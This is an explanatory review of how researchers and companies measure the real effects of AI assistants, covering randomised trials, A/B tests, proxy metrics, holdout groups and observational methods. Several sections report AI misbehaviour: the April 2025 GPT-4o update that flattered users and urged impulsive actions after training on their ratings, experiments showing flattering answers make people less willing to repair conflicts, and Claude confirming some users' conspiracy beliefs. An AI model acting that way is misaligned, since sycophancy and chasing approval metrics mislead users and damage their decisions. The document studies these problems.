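Gains in speed differ from gains in value because people change what they do when some tasks start taking less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, with each document or code change taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

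- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 33% more productive at it.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, a gain of 50%.

If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between these figures. For example, if value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The range widens as AI saves more time on some tasks. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". AI can speed up such tasks enormously even if they have very little value. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimate of the time saved by engineers on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as an upper bound.

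Company trials are much larger than METR's, but they mostly count activity. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. A random subset got GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The trials counted each pull request, a proposed change to shared code, as a task, but developers decide how much to put in each one. Peng (2024) registered the trials about 17 months after their listed end date, so the registry entry can't confirm that the researchers chose this measure in advance.

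The gain could be real, but METR's first trial shows how much a count can mislead. When developers in that trial could use AI, their tasks took longer, but they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, which anyone counting lines would have reported as a large improvement.

Microsoft also ran a trial of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, at 66 firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers, half of whom got the assistant for six months. Those with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12, and replied to about as many conversations as those without it. Time in meetings and the number of documents completed barely changed.

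Dillon and colleagues estimate that people who used the assistant in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours. In effect, they divide the 1.3-hour saving by the amount that access raised the share of regular users, which must have been about 36 percentage points. This attributes the entire saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

Less time on email is a lower cost, and its value depends on what people do with the hours they get back. Dillon and colleagues found longer stretches free of email but had no clear measure of productivity. Common workplace measures differ a good deal in how much they reveal about value:

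| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Lines of code, number of code changes | Activity, in units whose size the worker controls |
| Hours spent on email or meetings | The cost of coordinating work, not what the work achieves |
| Time to finish a task described in advance | Efficiency, if quality stays the same |
| Work that an independent reviewer accepts | Value, as far as the reviewer can judge it |
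| Faults after release, customers' problems solved | Value to the people who rely on the work |

Measures near the top of the table can improve while those near the bottom get worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites records from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. There was no control group, so AI may not account for all of this. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from models that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa doesn't infer from the increase in merged code that Anthropic's staff did eight times as much research.

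### What can replace a no-AI group

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on an older model, Opus 4.8, which became the comparator. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher on a coding benchmark. Access to it raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (−1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with no effect.

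The title of Hua's paper claims more than the merge rate can support. Developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5. In a sample Hua checked, the author did the merging in 95% of cases, and in 90% nobody else had approved the change. A model could produce the same change in half the time, or with fewer faults, without changing the merge rate. The number of pull requests merged each week had more room to grow. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). That makes a large immediate jump unlikely, but the comparison covers only the first week with each new model.

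An employer could run a better version of this comparison by giving a random half of the staff the new model version now and the other half the same version in two months. Nobody would have to work without AI, so few people would have a reason to refuse or to hide tasks. The trial would measure the effect of the upgrade, which the employer needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it.

A trial can also compare one assistant with another, but the result is harder to interpret because two assistants that perform equally well may both be helping or may both be making no difference. Without its usual-care group, the UCLA scribe trial could have compared Nabla with DAX but couldn't have shown that DAX saved little or no time.

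A trial can instead keep the model the same and randomise the workflow. For example, some teams might have a colleague review every AI-written change, while others have only the risky ones reviewed. Managers can act on the result directly, and it may stay useful longer than a comparison of two models that the developer will soon withdraw.

None of these designs measures the total effect of AI on someone's work. Adding up the gains from each upgrade since the last no-AI trial doesn't give the total either, because people take on different tasks with each new model. Differences between models are also likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so trials that compare models need more data. If tasks varied as much as those of the new developers in METR's second trial, a trial would need about 12 times as many tasks as those developers supplied to have an 80% chance of detecting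 a 5% difference in time.

A no-AI group is still practical where people haven't started using AI, which is a good reason to randomise access before a launch. Where people already use AI, a no-AI group will cost more. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests giving such questions real consequences by taking away some respondents' access for a month. If those respondents were chosen at random from people who had agreed to a price, the survey would also create a randomised no-AI group, including some heavy users whom a fee of $50 an hour didn't attract.

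## Experiments that companies run inside their products

An AI company can compare two model versions on its own users without asking anyone to give up AI. It randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B, then compares what the two groups do. Technology companies run these A/B tests constantly. An A/B test is a randomised trial, usually with far more people than any trial in a clinic or school. It is also pragmatic, since people use the product for their own purposes and mostly don't know that a test is under way. The usual weakness is the choice of outcome.

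### From assignment to launch

Software typically turns each user's ID into a random-looking number that determines which version the user sees. The same ID always gives the same number, so returning users keep the same version. A careful team first runs an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. Any difference beyond chance then points to a fault in the assignment or the data. The team also compares group sizes. If the split should be equal but one group is clearly larger, some users are probably missing from the data, and the groups may no longer be comparable.

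The metrics are mostly things the product already records. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The team should fix the length of the test in advance, often at a week or more, because a team that checks daily and stops at the first good result will launch too many useless changes. A simple launch rule is then

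launch B if D > z × SE

where D is B's average minus A's, SE is the standard error of that difference, and z is a threshold such as 1.96. Many companies add guardrails, which are metrics such as complaints that must not get worse by more than a set amount.

An experiment needs about 150,000 users per group to detect a rise from 60% to 60.5% in the share of users who return within a week, by the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the two groups together would have been 0.06% of its weekly users.

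An A/B test measures effects on return visits about as well as any method can. Ratings need slightly more care, because the share that are thumbs-up will rise if a new version drives its unhappiest users away before they rate anything. Counting thumbs-up per person assigned to each version is safer. But neither return visits nor ratings measure whether a user's rash cleared up or whether the advice about a landlord worked.

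### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o. It was clearly more sycophantic than the version it replaced, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

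In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

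Before launch, offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, showed no cause for concern, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the evaluations and A/B test despite the testers' unease, and afterwards called this "the wrong call".

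The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted the same kind of rating that the model had just been trained to increase, an example of Goodhart's law. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the test then counts the higher ratings as an improvement. Users may well have liked the new version, as the test indicated, though OpenAI published no figures from it. A larger test with the same metrics would only have measured their approval more precisely.

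OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, can block a launch even when A/B results are good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. These changes should make a repeat less likely, but none of them measures how people fared after taking the model's advice.

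### What flattering answers do to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans, comparing answers that endorsed what someone had done with answers that disapproved of it.

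In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one AI answer about it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the flattering chatbot to endorse people about as often as leading commercial models did. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

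| Effect of flattering answers | Scenario, tone also varied (804 people) | Scenario, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

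An ordinary A/B test would detect only the effects in the last two rows, and the flattering version did better on both in all three experiments. Participants said whether they would return, but nobody checked whether they did. The other effects also appeared in messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after disapproving answers, compared with 50% after flattering ones. Telling people that an answer came from an AI made them rate it lower but didn't make it less persuasive.

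These experiments can't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than none. They had no group without advice, and no neutral chatbot, because readers often took "neutral" answers as approval. Disapproving answers may have caused some of the gap by making people more conciliatory. Participants also reported their intentions straight after reading or chatting, so the effects may not last. In the British trial of personal advice, an early effect on well-being had gone within three weeks. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, and for them being less willing to apologise isn't obviously a harm. Still, a company choosing between these two versions would learn nothing about these effects from ratings and return visits.

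### Choosing proxies from past experiments

Companies know that their quick metrics can mislead, and larger companies use past A/B tests to choose better ones. They first pick a "north star", the metric that best represents success for the business, such as whether subscribers stay. Most product changes affect the north star too little for a single test to detect, so teams look for a more sensitive proxy that moved with it in earlier tests.

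A proxy metric should be sensitive in the short term and also detect long-term changes in the north star, the outcome the company ultimately wants to improve. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds that more sensitive proxies tend to be worse at detecting those long-term changes. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* combines the two requirements into a single score. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses past experiments at ShareChat, a short-video platform, to count how often each candidate metric showed an effect that wasn't real, missed a real effect or showed one in the wrong direction.

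Often a company can observe both metrics during the test, and has to decide how much to trust each. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes a rule for this at Netflix:

Z = aP + (1 − a)Y

Here P is the estimated effect on the proxy, Y is the estimated effect on the north star, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Netflix launches the change if Z is significantly above zero. The weight depends on how closely the two effects matched in past tests and on the size of the new test, since a large test can measure the north star well enough without the proxy.

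Chou used 15 tests with 50 treatment groups to calculate how much weight to give plays and how much to give clicks, the proxy for plays. Effects on clicks varied between tests by about 12 times their typical standard error, and effects on plays by only twice theirs. Under the best rule, plays got no weight when there were fewer than about two million users per group. Clicks got 52% of the weight at five million users per group and about 10% at 25 million.

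Relying on the proxy alone gets riskier as tests grow. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the north star and found that a proxy-only rule launched more of them in larger tests, because larger tests can detect even slight effects on the proxy. In this model, a change that has no effect on plays is as likely to raise clicks as to lower them, so the rule would approve about half of such changes in an enormous test. The same problem could be serious for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users if its developer decides launches on ratings alone.

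Even Netflix's main metric is a count of plays. Companies could use the same methods to find proxies for health or learning only if past tests had measured those outcomes.

### Holdout groups

Some effects appear only after months, when people have changed their habits. To detect them, a company can withhold a change, or a series of changes, from a small random share of users, called a holdout group.

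*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the slow effects of a product change from the immediate ones. After an A/B test lasting about three months, Google gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from how the earlier version had changed people's habits. To track this change during the test, Google also gave version B to a new set of users each day, chosen from people who normally had version A. These users and the long-term users of B had the same version that day, so comparing them showed the effect of experience with B.

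Short tests had suggested that showing more adverts earned more money. Longer tests showed that people who see many poor adverts learn to ignore them, and Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. An AI company could use the same design to study dependence. It could give a random group a more flattering or more hands-off assistant for three months, then give everyone the same assistant and see whether the groups still behaved differently.

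A holdout group can also show when a product change affects usage without a matching change in how much users value the product. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of adverts. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 53,000 users, with and without adverts, whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a given sum, and carried out a random sample of the offers. Users with adverts spent 9.4% less time on the site. But the median price for giving it up was $31.04 with adverts and $31.95 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (−$3.06 to +$1.25).

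Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. They also surveyed only active users. Facebook assigns people to the holdout group when they sign up, so the survey missed anyone whom adverts had already driven away, which could make adverts look less unpleasant than they are. The price a person demands is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since they might demand a lot to give up something they wish they used less. Asking for that price is still much better than asking how many minutes they spent, and the company could do so because it had kept the holdout group.

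### Predicting engagement before the test

A company training a model produces many more versions than it can test on users. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Li, Nath and colleagues describe a system they built at Meta that predicts the result of an A/B test before any user sees the new version. Each version answers 4,832 fixed prompts taken from real conversations, and a classifier estimates how likely the user would be to start another session within six hours. A formula then predicts the change in engagement from these estimates and a few other facts, including whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

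The researchers froze the system and applied it to eight later A/B tests, which contained 113 comparisons between a new version and its control. Engagement clearly changed in 68 of them. The system predicted a change in 75 and was right about 58, so its precision was 58/75, or 77%, and its recall was 58/68, or 85%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 81.1%:

F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 0.811

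The classifier's score alone reached 34.3% and pointed the wrong way 31 times, while the full system never pointed the wrong way. Much of the full system's advantage came from knowing the model's tier. Its F1 was 97.1% when the two versions came from different tiers and 66.7% when they came from the same tier. The classifier alone reached 63.0% within a tier, and the full system's gain over it could be due to chance. Teams mostly want to choose between versions in the same tier, so the same-tier result is more relevant to them. The predictions came first, but the researchers chose how to analyse the results after the tests had finished.

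The system predicts engagement, meaning how much people use the assistant. Li and colleagues point out that someone may return within six hours because the first answer was useful or because it wasn't, and they advise against using the system as a measure of welfare or as a reason to launch. They use it only to decide which versions to A/B test. Even so, a version that solves people's problems in one visit could look weak and never reach a test that might have shown its value.

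### Whose outcome a sales agent improves

The company that pays for a sales agent and the person who talks to it may want different things. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports an experiment with an agent called Javo on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. From May to September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, Javo or an agent built on GPT-5.2, with human chat staff as a fourth option on 20 sites. On the 85 sites that took payments, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (5.1% to 14.9%). This intention-to-treat result includes the roughly 92% of visitors who never wrote to Javo.

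Benjamin Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and the paper reports no independent statistical review, study registration or outside ethics approval, so an outside check would be worthwhile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Together, these figures imply that revenue per visitor was about 6% lower with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94). That is possible but surprising, because most visitors ignored the assistant.

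Even if every figure is right, revenue per visitor measures the seller's outcome. It rises whether an agent helps someone find a sofa that fits or talks them into one they can't afford. The experiment also checked for harm to buyers. Buyers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without it, and complaints and cancellations were no higher with Javo. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of the agent's messages. These results are some evidence against outright deception, but return rates miss many regretted purchases because people often keep them.

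To measure outcomes for shoppers, researchers would need to survey a random sample of visitors from each group a month later, asking whether they had found what they needed, what they had paid and whether they were still happy with the purchase. The sample would have to include people who bought nothing, because an agent changes who buys and a survey of buyers alone would compare different kinds of people.

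### Outcomes a company could add

Delayed surveys would suit most assistants. They work best when the questions are about events, such as whether the repair held, whether the user spoke to their sister, or whether the insurer paid. If 70% of users with the old version had solved their problem two weeks later, and 71% of users with the new version had, detecting the difference would take about 33,000 answers per group, or 330,000 invitations per group if one person in ten replies. That is too many for a hospital, but a large chatbot company could send them in a day. As with dropouts in the chatbot trials, missing replies could bias the comparison, so the company should pay users to reply and check which ones didn't.

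For some tasks, the company can check success later from its own data. The maker of a coding assistant could check whether a code change was still in place a month later, and a tutoring app could withhold its hints on one question the following week to see whether the student can answer without them. Success is harder to check in customer service, because a customer who doesn't write again may have had the problem solved or may have given up. The company would need to ask a sample of those customers.

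Exam results, prescriptions and hospital visits are in other organisations' records, and a company would need users' consent to link to them. It should ask before assigning a version, so that the version can't affect who agrees. If it invited 1% of 500 million users and one in 20 agreed, it would have 250,000 people. That would be enough to detect the one-fifth fall in hospitalisation or death that the Kenyan trial was far too small to detect. But two versions of a chatbot would probably differ by less than that, and the people who consent may not be typical users. Linking health records to private conversations also creates a serious privacy risk, so this method makes sense mainly for products that claim to improve health or education.

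These outcomes take weeks or months to appear, and few companies will delay every launch that long. They could launch the new version to most users, keep a small random group on the old one, and compare the two groups' outcomes after three months. If the new version made outcomes worse by more than an agreed margin, they could withdraw it, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o. After a few dozen such comparisons, a company could test which of its quick metrics predict users' outcomes, using the methods that Netflix applies to clicks and plays.

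## Evidence from deployed systems without randomisation

Most organisations that use an AI assistant never randomised access to it. They made it available, and their records cover both people who used it and people who didn't. Researchers can still draw conclusions about the assistant's effects from such records, known as real-world evidence, but they need a method other than randomisation to make the two groups comparable.

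### Writing the protocol of a trial nobody ran

Epidemiologists often use target trial emulation, a method associated mainly with Miguel Hernán and James Robins. They write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow.

Suppose a health insurer offers members with high blood pressure an assistant that answers questions about diet and medication, and wants to know whether it keeps them out of hospital.

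| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation from records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with high blood pressure who have never used the assistant | The same, judged only from records up to that day |
| Start of follow-up | Day of random assignment | A clinic visit at which the member could have started |
| Strategies compared | Start the assistant that day, or don't | Members who started that day, and members who didn't |
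| Outcome | Hospital admission within 12 months | The same, from insurance claims |
| Adjustment | Little needed, because chance formed the groups | Age, blood pressure, medicines and earlier admissions, all from before the visit |

The insurer leaves out existing users because members who disliked the assistant or got too ill to use it have already stopped. Non-users have no first day of use, so the insurer tracks both groups from the clinic visit. It can also treat each visit as a new small trial. For example, a member who doesn't start using the assistant until June is a non-user in the March trial and a user in the June trial.

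The insurer can adjust by giving more weight to people whose choice was unusual for their traits. If p is the estimated chance that someone with a given set of traits starts using the assistant, each starter counts as 1/p people and each non-starter as 1/(1 − p). Suppose 80 of 100 younger members start and 20 of 100 older ones do. Each younger starter counts as 1.25 people and each older one as 5, so the weighted starters are 100 younger and 100 older people. The weighted non-starters have the same age mix.

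The weights balance only the traits in the records. Comparing members who start the assistant with members who start an ordinary reminder app would help balance the unrecorded traits, because both groups have decided to do something about their blood pressure. It would also change the question to whether the assistant is better than the app.

### Counting only the people who stayed

Defining a user as someone who kept using the tool for, say, three months can make a tool with no effect appear to have a large benefit, even if the groups started out identical. Analysts are often drawn to this definition because they feel that people who tried the tool once hardly count as users.

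Suppose the assistant has no effect. A thousand members start using it and a thousand similar members don't. In each group, 100 people go into hospital in the first three months and another 100 during the rest of the year. All the assistant users who go into hospital in those first three months stop using it.

| Who counts as a user | Admissions among users | Admissions among non-users |
|---|---|---|
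| Everyone who started | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Only those still using it after three months | 100 of 900 (11%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| The same, with early leavers moved to the non-users | 100 of 900 (11%) | 300 of 1,100 (27%) |

Epidemiologists call those first three months "immortal time", because nobody could go into hospital during them and still count as a user. The error can also make a good tool look bad. People who find work stop using a job-search assistant, so its long-term users are mostly people who are still looking.

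The remedy is to follow everyone from the day they start using the assistant, whether or not they continue, much as intention-to-treat analysis does in a trial. This estimates the effect of starting to use it. To estimate the effect of continued use, analysts need regular data on why people stop, to give more weight to people who continued despite resembling those who stopped.

### Difference-in-differences

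If the records cover the same people before the tool arrived, researchers can use each group's own past to deal with some of the traits nobody recorded. Suppose two support teams solve these numbers of customer problems per person per day:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that gets the assistant | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Team that doesn't | 16 | 18 | +2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is (26 − 20) − (18 − 16) = 4. Comparing the teams afterwards would give 8, which includes the first team's existing lead. Comparing the first team with its own past would give 6, which includes whatever helped both teams, such as a simpler product.

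The estimate is right only if the first team would also have gained 2 without the assistant. This is the parallel-trends assumption, and nobody can observe whether it holds. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier months. This check is useful, but it can't rule out the effect of something else that happened at the same time as the launch. For example, if trainees on the first team were getting better at the job and would have lifted the team to 25 anyway, the assistant added only 1.

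The estimated effect also depends on whether we assume the teams share an absolute or a percentage trend. The second team's gain of 2 is 12.5%. If the first team would have gained the same percentage without the assistant, it would have reached 22.5, and the effect is 3.5.

### A customer-support assistant introduced in stages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, covers 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a large American software company. The agents, most of whom worked from the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 of the agents had it at some point in the period covered by the data.

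In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. But the first group had resolved 2.0 an hour before getting the assistant, so 0.3 of the gap of 0.8 already existed. The estimated effect was 0.47 problems an hour when the researchers adjusted only for date and location. It fell to 0.30, or 15%, when they also compared each agent with their own earlier record and adjusted for growing experience.

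| Measure | Average before | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not significant |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | −0.12 points |

The last two rows matter because an agent can easily shorten chats by ending them without solving the customer's problem. That doesn't seem to have happened on average. But some of the subcontractors who employed agents didn't record quality consistently, so the results for resolved problems come from a smaller group than the results for speed.

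With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Similarly, agents in their first month gained about 0.7 problems an hour, while those with more than a year of experience gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The developer had trained the model to favour the replies of top performers, so the assistant may have passed their habits on to other agents. The top performers themselves had small but significant falls in resolution rate and customer satisfaction, perhaps because they found it easier to accept a decent suggestion than to write a better reply.

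Whether the 15% estimate is reliable depends on why some agents got the assistant earlier. Much of the delay had little to do with the agents, because two trainers with other full-time duties ran all the sessions and the contract capped the number of users. But managers chose who went first, and they could have picked people who were about to improve. That would not easily explain why the improvement appeared in the first month and lasted. The estimate was also similar under methods designed to avoid the bias that arises in staged rollouts when effects grow over time.

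The company had randomised about 50 agents in a pilot, but the researchers couldn't find out who was in the control group. They instead compared the treated agents with all other agents who lacked the tool. The result was similar, but this comparison was not randomised.

Agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10%, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%. As with heavy chatbot use, this is only a correlation, because agents chose how many suggestions to follow.

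### Outages, bans and instrumental variables

Sometimes an accident changes who uses a tool. An instrumental variable is something that affects use of the tool, is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that use. The simplest estimate divides one change by another:

effect of use = change in outcome ÷ change in use

Suppose an outage cuts the share of chats with AI help from 70% to 10%, and the share of problems solved falls from 82% to 79%. Dividing the 3-point fall in problems solved by the 60-point fall in AI help gives an estimated effect of 5 percentage points in the chats that lost it. The trial of Microsoft's Copilot at 66 firms used the same calculation, dividing the effect of offering Copilot by the rise in regular use, but its instrument was random assignment instead of an outage.

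An outage is a bad instrument if a surge of customers with an unusually hard problem caused it, or if it also took down the customer records. The support company's outage on 10 September 2020 was a better instrument. An engineer's load test crashed the assistant, and almost no chats got suggestions.

Even that outage can't show the assistant's total effect, because agents may still benefit from what they learned while using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, compared with before agents had the tool, chats were 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. The agents had probably learned from the assistant, since the gains during outages grew with months of exposure and appeared mainly among those who had followed its suggestions closely. Comparing outages only with periods when the tool was working would miss this learning and suggest that the assistant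 was useless or slowed people down. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, but the problem applies to any tool that teaches its users something.

A ban made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, so researchers can compare Italian workers with workers in neighbouring countries before and during the ban. Some Italians got round it with software that hides a user's location. If the usage data count these people as non-users, they overstate the fall in use, and dividing the change in outcomes by that fall understates the effect of using ChatGPT. The 19 days without Claude Fable 5 are weak evidence about working with no AI, because most developers switched to an older model.

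The support study also used an instrumental variable to check for favouritism by managers. It replaced each agent's start date with the date when the first person on their team got the assistant. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, so there is no sign that managers inflated the first estimate by choosing stronger agents. The instrument is imperfect because managers who are keen to start their teams early may also run them better in other ways.

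### Outcomes the tool could not affect

Researchers can test for hidden differences between users and non-users by checking an outcome the assistant shouldn't affect. Suppose members who use the blood-pressure assistant have 20% fewer hospital admissions for heart disease than members who don't, and also 15% fewer injuries in road accidents. Since the assistant gives no driving advice, its users are probably more careful or better off, and the same traits may explain most of the 20%.

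Such an outcome is called a negative control. It works best when the suspected traits affect it about as strongly as they affect the real outcome. Finding no difference in the negative control is only partly reassuring, since a trait could affect heart disease but not car crashes. Subtracting the 15% from the 20% would be right only if the bias were the same size in both outcomes.

The outcome from before the tool existed is another good check. A chatbot can't have raised anyone's pay in 2021.

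### Pay and hours in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seem likely to affect, including teachers, journalists, accountants and software developers. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar non-users without encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are not evidence that chatbots raised pay.

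Workers who used computers in the 1980s earned more than those who didn't, but John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found in 1997 that workers who used pencils also earned more. The pay gap may therefore have reflected differences between the workers or their jobs rather than an effect of using computers.

After adjusting for the earlier gaps, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Their confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%, compared with 1% in an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). They also found no significant effect among daily users or in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for individual occupations are less precise.

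Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change their total hours or cut young workers' share of employment by more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the 0.6-point fall in that share across these occupations. Any firms that stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them, but hadn't yet adopted it, would be in the comparison group, which would make the estimated effect too small.

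Chatbot users did move into new occupations more than non-users, with a difference by December 2024 equivalent to about 4% of a full-time job. Those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them get into better-paid work. But the survey recorded use at the end of the period, so someone who changed jobs in 2023 and started using a chatbot in 2024 to cope with the new job looks the same in the data as someone whom a chatbot helped to move. A target trial would have classified people as users or non-users before counting any moves.

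The sample also includes only people who still worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it misses any translator or clerk whom AI had already pushed out. Humlum and Vestergaard partly fill this gap by following everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including people who later left. These workers' hours didn't fall either.

Difference-in-differences also can't detect an effect that users and non-users share, because the subtraction removes it. The economists think any such effect is small, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. But people may not notice that they missed a pay rise they would otherwise have received.

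### How tasks can speed up while pay stays flat

The American company's agents resolved 15% more problems, while pay in Denmark did not change. Both findings can be true, because several things have to happen before faster work raises anyone's pay.

One reason is that the average time saved was small, at 3% in the 2025 version of the Danish study. If all of that had reached pay, earnings would have risen by about 3%, which the study rules out. If a third of it had, earnings would have risen by 1%, which is too small a change to detect with confidence. A specialised tool will also save more time in a job that consists almost entirely of chats than a general chatbot will save a teacher who uses it now and then.

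That can't be the full explanation, because even workers who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in earnings. Some of them probably overestimated the saving, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Others may have saved the time without earning more. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some of those tasks exist only because of AI, such as checking whether students used a chatbot for their homework. Employers may keep part of the gain or pass it on to customers. Workers may also accept the same pay for a job that has become easier.

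The available data don't show who got the gain. The Danish researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so the flat wages they found are weak evidence that assistants aren't making firms more productive. The support study found a 15% gain in one task but had no data on pay, which makes it weak evidence that workers will be better off. Both studies also describe tools that are now old.

### What conversation logs can describe

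AI companies have access to users' conversations, which most outside researchers lack. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a four-level scale. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

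About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

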